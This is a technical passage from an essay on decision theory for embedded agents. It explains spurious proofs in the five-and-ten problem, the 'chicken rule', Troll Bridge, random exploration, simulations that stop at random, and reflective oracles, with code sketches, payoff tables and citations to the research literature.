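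The difficulty is defining "external". The proposal belongs to a series of posts from MATS, a research programme, and the others in the series use the idea without defining it exactly. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward Hacking* models an agent as having direct access only to its internal states, which interact with the world through intermediaries such as the senses. External reference is whatever lets the agent pursue things in the world and not just their internal stand-ins. In the post's example, Alice wants to be successful. She could protect her sense of success by applying only to a university that is sure to accept her, but guilt about how this would look to a friend may push her to apply to a better one. The friend's imagined view keeps her closer to the real goal. The example illustrates what an outside perspective could do for an agent but gives no procedure for constructing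 one.

*An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* divides the world into the agent, the external world, and the dynamics between them, which include observations and actions. The simulation in matched bills fits badly into this division because it is in the external world but computes the agent's own choice. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* suggests that agency doesn't fit a clear, discrete separation between agent and environment. If so, there may be no general answer to whether a copy is an outside party.

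For programs, we can also choose what the agent may know about its copy. Suppose A treats the simulation as a separate agent, B, but still knows that B has the same code. PA can then prove B() = A(), so every statement about B is also a statement about A, and the spurious proof is available again despite the copy's new name.

Suppose instead that A forgets that the code is the same and estimates a probability q that B will pick the $10. Matched bills becomes a game between two players who want to coordinate:

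```
take the $5:     5 × (1 − q)
take the $10:    10 × q
```

Taking the $10 is better only if q is greater than 1/3. An agent that starts with a lower estimate takes the $5, and so does its copy, which confirms the estimate. This is the bad fixed point of the outer-only override. The proposal doesn't specify how to obtain q.

In mismatched bills, treating the copy as another player does help, provided that each run can randomise independently. If the other run picks the $10 with probability q, the $5 is worth 5q on average and the $10 is worth 10(1 − q). These are equal when q is 2/3. If both runs pick the $10 with that probability, neither can gain by changing alone, and the agent earns $3.33 on average. This is more than any deterministic program earns, which is nothing, but less than the $3.75 it would earn if each run flipped a fair coin. The agent finds this better policy only if it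 recognises that changing its own probability also changes the other run's, a connection it ignores when it treats the copy as another player.

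## Keeping the self-model and excluding bad fixed points

Evaluating a changed copy protects the agent from spurious proofs about itself, but someone has to mark where the copy goes. Removing A's code from the axioms also works, but then the agent can't recognise a rewritten version of itself. Other fixes keep all of A's code in the agent's model and change how it decides or how it predicts itself.

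### Playing chicken with the universe

In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious value of the $10 bill depends on a proof that the agent won't take that bill. Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that would make every such proof false: if the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this "playing chicken with the universe" and builds it into a proof-searching agent. For the two bills, the agent is:

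```
def A():
    for a in 5, 10:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for a in 5, 10:
        value[a] = a payoff u for which PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        (if there is none, give up)
    return the a with the highest value[a]
```

If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the first loop never returns anything and A always reaches the second loop. Suppose PA proved that A will not return a particular bill. A would then return the first such bill it checked, so PA would have proved something false.

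The unused loop still matters because it is part of A's code, so it affects what PA can prove about A. Slepnev demonstrates this with Newcomb's problem in two steps:

1. From U's code alone, PA proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.
2. Suppose PA also proved a different payoff for one box, such as $42. One action can't have two payoffs, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The first loop would then take one box, and PA would be unsound.

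Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. The same argument works for matched bills, where U's code gives $5 for returning 5 and $10 for returning 10, so the agent takes the $10. In mismatched bills, both provable payoffs are zero, so the two actions tie.

This agent can still recognise a rewritten copy of itself whenever PA can prove the two equivalent, because A's code stays among the axioms. Slepnev makes this point in reply to a reader who wondered whether U's code alone would be enough.

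The argument requires the formal system to be sound, not just consistent. Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make the system inconsistent, and corrected this after a reader pointed out the difference. Suppose the agent uses S, which is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is S. But S proves that every sentence has a proof, including "A() ≠ 5". So S proves that the first loop returns 5, and therefore proves "A() ≠ 10". The real agent finds no proof of "A() ≠ 5", finds the proof of "A() ≠ 10", and takes the $10 whatever the bills are worth.

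### What the oracle is for

The first loop has to establish that no proof exists, which an ordinary program can't do by searching, because the search might never end. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a program halts. The agent uses it to check whether a program that searches for a particular proof would ever stop.

A halting oracle can't answer every question about programs that call it, and one reader objected that A and U are such programs. Slepnev replied that the agent asks the oracle only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs, although the sentences they try to prove may be about A.

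Without the oracle, the designer has to limit the length of the search, and Slepnev objects that nothing in U's code determines the right limit. If the second loop finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, that proof and the genuine proof that it yields $10 together prove that the agent won't take the $10. The first loop can find this combined proof only if its limit is long enough to cover both parts. If U runs for a billion steps before paying the $10, the genuine proof alone may be a billion steps long.

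A limited search can also miss a fact while finding another that implies it. Scott Garrabrant's example is a theorem prover that fails to prove "I take 5" but does prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The first loop would find nothing to contradict, and the second could use the longer sentence to complete Löb's argument. An unlimited search avoids this problem because whatever follows from a theorem is also a theorem.

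The rule has a drawback even with the oracle. PA can't prove what A will do, so another agent that relies on proofs may be unable to predict it. Slepnev's result covers a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs, but Slepnev had no good solution for cases where the agents or their payoffs differ. The agent gives up if some action has no provable payoff.

### The only search order that always works

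Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proves that a class of simple agents needs this rule, even though it looks like an arbitrary patch. An agent in this class has a finite set of actions and a list of possible payoffs for each action a. It goes through each list in order and stores the first payoff u for which PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favour of the highest-numbered action.

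The theorem assumes that the agent has a halting oracle, that PA is sound, and that A's code, which PA can reason about, includes the search order. It also assumes that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, so two agents that take the same action earn the same payoff, and that the world is transparent, meaning that PA can prove the true payoff of each action. The five-and-ten problem and both versions of the matching game satisfy these conditions for deterministic agents.

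For each action, the agent can store only the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proves a false payoff as well as the true one, it also proves that the agent won't take the action. Every statement of the form "if the agent takes it, the payoff is u" is then provable, so the search stops at the first entry. For the five-and-ten problem, with the $10 bill numbered higher, the theorem gives these results:

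| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 5 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. In the third row, Löb's theorem produces a spurious proof against the $5, which is harmless because the $5 is the worse choice.

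A designer who already knew the payoffs could pick any of the last three orders. Benson-Tilsen proves that one strategy guarantees the best action in every world of this kind, even if the designer knows only the available actions and possible payoffs. The agent must start every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest. This is another form of the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would store the top value for that action and so favour it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that their evaluator, which looks for the best outcomes first, is safe for this reason when it evaluates itself.

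The theorem compares search orders for agents that reason about their own unmodified code, so it doesn't cover Hickman's operator. Benson-Tilsen notes that, under these assumptions, an agent could get correct answers by evaluating other policies instead of itself. He considers the harder method because he wants to understand agents that use logic to recognise their own copies.

He also has reservations about the rule. By design, it damages the agent's knowledge of itself, and an agent allowed to edit its own code might delete it. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this might only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal.

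### A world that punishes the rule

The chicken rule can itself cause a bad decision if the world responds to it. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, imagines a troll who blows up a bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". With the two bills, the troll's world could be:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10 and the chicken rule was the reason:
        return 4.99
    return A()
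```

Suppose the agent uses probabilities and is certain of everything PA proves. If it assigns probability zero to taking a bill, it takes that bill. Otherwise it takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. If PA is sound, the agent never assigns probability zero to taking either bill, so every such agent earns what it would earn in the five-and-ten problem.

If PA proves that taking the $10 bill yields $4.99, the agent will expect $4.99 from that bill and $5 from the other, so it could take the $10 only because of the chicken rule. In that case U would pay $4.99. The statement is therefore true if PA proves it, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove it, and the agent takes the $5.

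The agent is certain of the bad result, rather than weighing a small risk of it. If it were 99% confident that it would take the $10 for a good reason, it would expect 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4.99 = $9.95. The rule that removes the old spurious proof can be used to construct a new one.

One reader thought the agent was reasonable not to cross, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is wise, and it could prove that only if its logic were inconsistent. The reply was that a chess player can't judge a move by first assuming that only an insane player would make it. Whether the move is insane depends on its consequences, so the player has to work those out without that assumption. This reply seems right about what the agent should believe, but it doesn't give a rule for forming such beliefs.

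### Exploring at random

An agent can also avoid predicting itself by sometimes acting at random. *Troll Bridge* relates this to the chicken rule. It first changes "take any action that has probability zero" to "take any action that has probability below e", then replaces that with taking each action at random with a small probability. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it would treat exploration as a separate situation and not apply what it learned to its ordinary choices.

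In the five-and-ten problem, exploration works, since an agent that tries the $10 bill gets $10. In matched bills, the result depends on what the simulation does when the agent explores. Suppose the simulation normally returns 5, and with probability e picks either bill at random, independently of the agent. It then returns 10 with probability e/2, so the average payoffs are:

```
take the $5:     5 × (1 − e/2)  =  5 − 2.5e
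take the $10:    10 × e/2       =  5e
```

The $10 is better only if 5e is greater than 5 − 2.5e, which means that e must be greater than 2/3.

| e | Average from the $5 | Average from the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $4.975 | $0.05 |
| 0.5 | $3.75 | $2.50 |
| 2/3 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| 1 | $2.50 | $5.00 |

An agent that explores 1% of the time therefore learns that the $10 bill is worth about five cents. This estimate is accurate for the times it takes the $10 by chance, but it doesn't measure what the agent would earn by always taking the $10. Here, the agent can solve the problem by exploring a lot at first, switching to the $10, and then exploring less. In the version of matched bills with the $100 offer, no amount of independent exploration is enough, because the $5 earns more whichever prediction is made.

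In mismatched bills, an agent that explores a little never settles, because it always learns to take the bill that its simulation doesn't usually pick.

In the matched bills case, exploration makes the better policy look bad. For the security guard applicant, it makes stealing look like a good policy, because an unpredictable theft may go unpunished, while a settled policy of stealing would lose them the job.

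Both errors would disappear if the random choices were shared. If one coin made both the simulation and the final run return 10, the agent would find that the $10 bill is worth $10. A reader suggested to Slepnev that the agent could imagine a small chance that its program had been replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev answered that this gives the right result in Newcomb's problem if the replacement affects both runs together, but probably not if it affects them independently. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes. If the replacements are independent, taking both is worth $1,000 more on average, whatever the predictor's run does, whereas under a shared replacement taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

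In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant explains that if an agent has private random bits that affect nothing else in the world, learning from them amounts to causal decision theory. In matched bills, private exploration therefore has the same effect as an outer-only override. To get the effect of an all-calls override, someone has to find every copy and connect their random bits.

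The same discussion contains a close relative of matched bills. Two agents with the same source code each choose $5 or $10, and a consistency checker gives both of them nothing if they differ. Garrabrant used the example against a proposal in which an agent never gives either bill a probability of exactly zero. The agent looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on p, its probability of taking the $10, and assumes that the relationship is a straight line. It can prove two different lines:

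```
5 + 5p     because the twin does whatever the agent does
5 − 5p     because, by Löb's theorem, the twin takes the $5
```

If the agent falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, both it and its twin take the $5, which completes Löb's argument. Garrabrant suggested that the agent could instead take an action on which the two lines disagree, in this case the $10. He thought this was very similar to the chicken rule, and that an agent with such a rule would hardly need the rest of the proposal.

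The commenter replied that if both twins have a tiny chance of doing something else, neither can prove what the other will do, and the expected payoff rounds to $10. But that calculation assumes both normally take the $10. If both normally take the $5, it gives about $5.

Exploration also has practical drawbacks. Garrabrant points out that an agent that keeps exploring will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could explore only in simulated worlds and learn from those, but then it would have to assume that its real surroundings don't respond to what happens in the simulations.

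The troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random to explore. *Troll Bridge* shows that an agent that reasons logically still becomes certain that crossing is bad in this case. One version of the agent may cross safely and collect the reward for a long time before it finds the Löbian proof and stops. An ordinary learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs can do better if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, because it will usually cross deliberately and be safe.

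*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers a stricter troll that also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings. No agent can build such a record, so none is ever rewarded. That world is unfair, and an agent that refuses to cross in it has made no mistake. In the original problem, by contrast, the agent could have crossed safely.

### Simulations that stop at random

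An agent that runs itself in full never halts, and one that stops at a fixed depth can give an answer that depends on the depth. A third method is to stop at random. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses this method for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's program cooperates with a small probability e and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it.

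If two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first in turn. Eventually one of the simulations cooperates without running another simulation. Every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

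The method needs no proofs, so it works with programs too complicated to analyse. It also treats programs that behave alike in the same way, so it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, unlike the opponent that rejected Hickman's constant agents. A player could earn more by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, and AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, covers how to avoid cooperating in that case.

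For the two bills, the agent could be:

```
def A():
    with probability e:
        return 5
    p = A()
    return the best response to p
```

The chain of simulations ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/e runs, or 100 when e is 0.01.

Random termination makes the program halt, but in matched bills the designer's default still determines which bill the agent takes, as it did with a fixed depth. The agent always gets $5 with a default of 5, and would always get $10 with a default of 10.

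In mismatched bills, each level reverses the answer from the level below. With a default of 5, the agent returns 10 when the number of levels above the bottom is odd, which has probability (1 − e)/(2 − e). For e = 0.1, this is 9/19, or about 47%. If the two calls in U use independent random numbers, the agent earns $3.74 on average, close to the $3.75 it would earn by flipping a fair coin. If they use the same random numbers, both calls stop at the same depth and return the same bill, so the agent earns nothing.

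The program must run only one simulation at a time. If it started a separate simulation for each bill, each run would start two more with probability 1 − e, and for small e the number of runs would tend to grow without limit. When e is 0.1, the whole process would halt only one time in nine.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this problem for games with several players. Each program first draws a random depth, then runs the other programs with altered random inputs so that each simulated program draws a smaller depth. The nesting always ends, but the expected running time is infinite for small e. If the program stores and reuses the result of each simulation, the expected time is finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/e.

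They also prove that when such programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player to. These payoffs are sustained in a program equilibrium, where no player could do better by submitting a different program.

We can apply this to matched bills by treating the two runs as players who each receive the payoff. A player can limit the other to an average of $3.33 by picking the $10 with probability 1/3. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which both get $10, but it doesn't exclude bad outcomes, because it also allows one in which both get $5 and others with any average above $3.33.

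Without shared random numbers, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes, and the lost outcomes can be good ones. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. One pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays fixed throughout each of the others' simulations. A quarter of the time, another pirate sees only cooperation in its simulations and has to cooperate. The others can't time their punishment to match the real defection, so the defector averages more than 10 pieces whatever punishment they choose. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs. In matched bills, by contrast, two programs that always return 5 are an equilibrium with or without shared random numbers.

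### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Random termination finds a self-prediction by running the program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, instead assume a device that supplies a prediction already consistent with how the program will respond to it. Let M be a program that returns 0 or 1, and may itself call the oracle O. The question O(M, p) asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. A *reflective oracle* answers according to these rules:

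```
if M returns 1 with probability above p:    O(M, p) = 1
if M returns 1 with probability below p:    O(M, p) = 0
if the probability is exactly p:            O(M, p) may be random
```

The last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalised fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle follows these rules for every such program at once.

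An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with a single question. Let v₅ and v₁₀ be the payoffs, divided by 10, when the world runs with the agent's final output forced to 5 or 10. The agent is then:

```
E()  =  1 with probability (v10 − v5 + 1) / 2, otherwise 0
A()  =  10 if O(E, 1/2) = 1, otherwise 5
```

E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the $10 has the higher expected payoff, so the oracle's answer is always a best action. E refers to the world, which may run A again. Kleene's theorem provides the source code needed for this reference. Each run of A calls the oracle once and stops, so there is no infinite regress.

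This is an outer-only override, which Fallenstein and colleagues intend because they are modelling causal decision theory. In matched bills, the simulation remains a separate run of A. Let q be the probability that a run of A returns 10. Calls to the oracle are independent, so the average payoffs are the same as for an agent that treats its copy as another player. The two bills are equally good when q is 1/3 in matched bills and 2/3 in mismatched bills.

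In matched bills, a q above 1/3 makes the agent always take the $10, so q must be 1, and a q below 1/3 makes it always take the $5, so q must be 0. At exactly 1/3, the oracle may answer at random, with the probability that keeps q at 1/3. In mismatched bills, a q below 2/3 would make the agent always take the $10, and a q above 2/3 would make it always take the $5. Neither is consistent, so q must be 2/3.

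| Problem | Probability of returning 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Matched bills | 0 | $5.00 |
| Matched bills | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Matched bills | 1 | $10.00 |
| Mismatched bills | 2/3 | $3.33 |

The mismatched bills problem, which had no fixed point among definite predictions, now has one. The matched bills problem, which had two, now has a third that is worse than either. The theorem guarantees that every such problem has at least one fixed point, but it doesn't provide a way to choose among several.

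Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is true in general. When several of these agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing alone. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. One oracle therefore gives the agent $10 in matched bills and another gives it $5. Each answers every question correctly, so the agent can't tell from the answers that it has the worse one.

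The rules don't require the oracle to pick the best solution, though someone could add that requirement. For a limited set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to build the oracle with any method for finding Nash equilibria, so its answers depend on which equilibrium that method finds. In Newcomb's problem, choosing the oracle carefully would not help, because the only fixed point is to take both boxes.

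### Learning to predict oneself

Recent work replaces the perfect oracle with agents that learn. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct strategies for players who may know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. The strategies are limit-computable: a program can keep revising its answer until it is right, but it never signals that it has finished. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even an unknown one.

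This is a strong result about whether learning can succeed at all, because players who learn about each other face the same regress as an agent that simulates itself. But convergence to equilibrium doesn't imply that the players will find the $10, because two players who settle on the $5 in matched bills have reached an exact Nash equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues give the agent beliefs about whole universes, including the part that produces the agent's own actions. From these beliefs the agent derives a self-model, which gives the probability of its next action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of what it will observe after that action. Because both models come from the same beliefs, the agent can treat its own action as evidence about what others predicted it would do.

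In matched bills, this can lead to the $10. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to a universe in which every run of its program returns 5, and 0.1 to one in which every run returns 10. If it supposes that it takes the $10, only the second universe remains possible, so it expects $10. But now change its beliefs to include a fault that turns a final 5 into a 10 after the simulation has finished:

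| Universe | Probability | Payoff if the agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every run returns 5 | 0.89 | (impossible) |
| Every run returns 10 | 0.01 | $10 |
| The simulation returns 5 and a fault changes the choice to 10 | 0.10 | $0 |

Given that it takes the $10, the agent now has only a one in eleven chance of a match, so it expects about $0.91 from that choice and takes the $5 instead. That result is more evidence for the first universe. As with the cosmic ray, whether the agent takes the $10 depends on its beliefs about how it might come to do so.

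*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) examines what happens when such learning converges. It defines a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's model is perfectly accurate about everything that actually happens and each agent does what is best according to its model. The definition does not constrain what an agent believes about actions it never takes. The paper proves that if its self-predicting agents reach a fixed point where their predictive models are perfect, they are in such an equilibrium.

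In matched bills, the definition allows an agent that always takes the $5 and expects nothing from the $10. Unlike Nash equilibrium, the definition also allows this agent in the plain five-and-ten problem, where its belief about the $10 is false but it never tests that belief.
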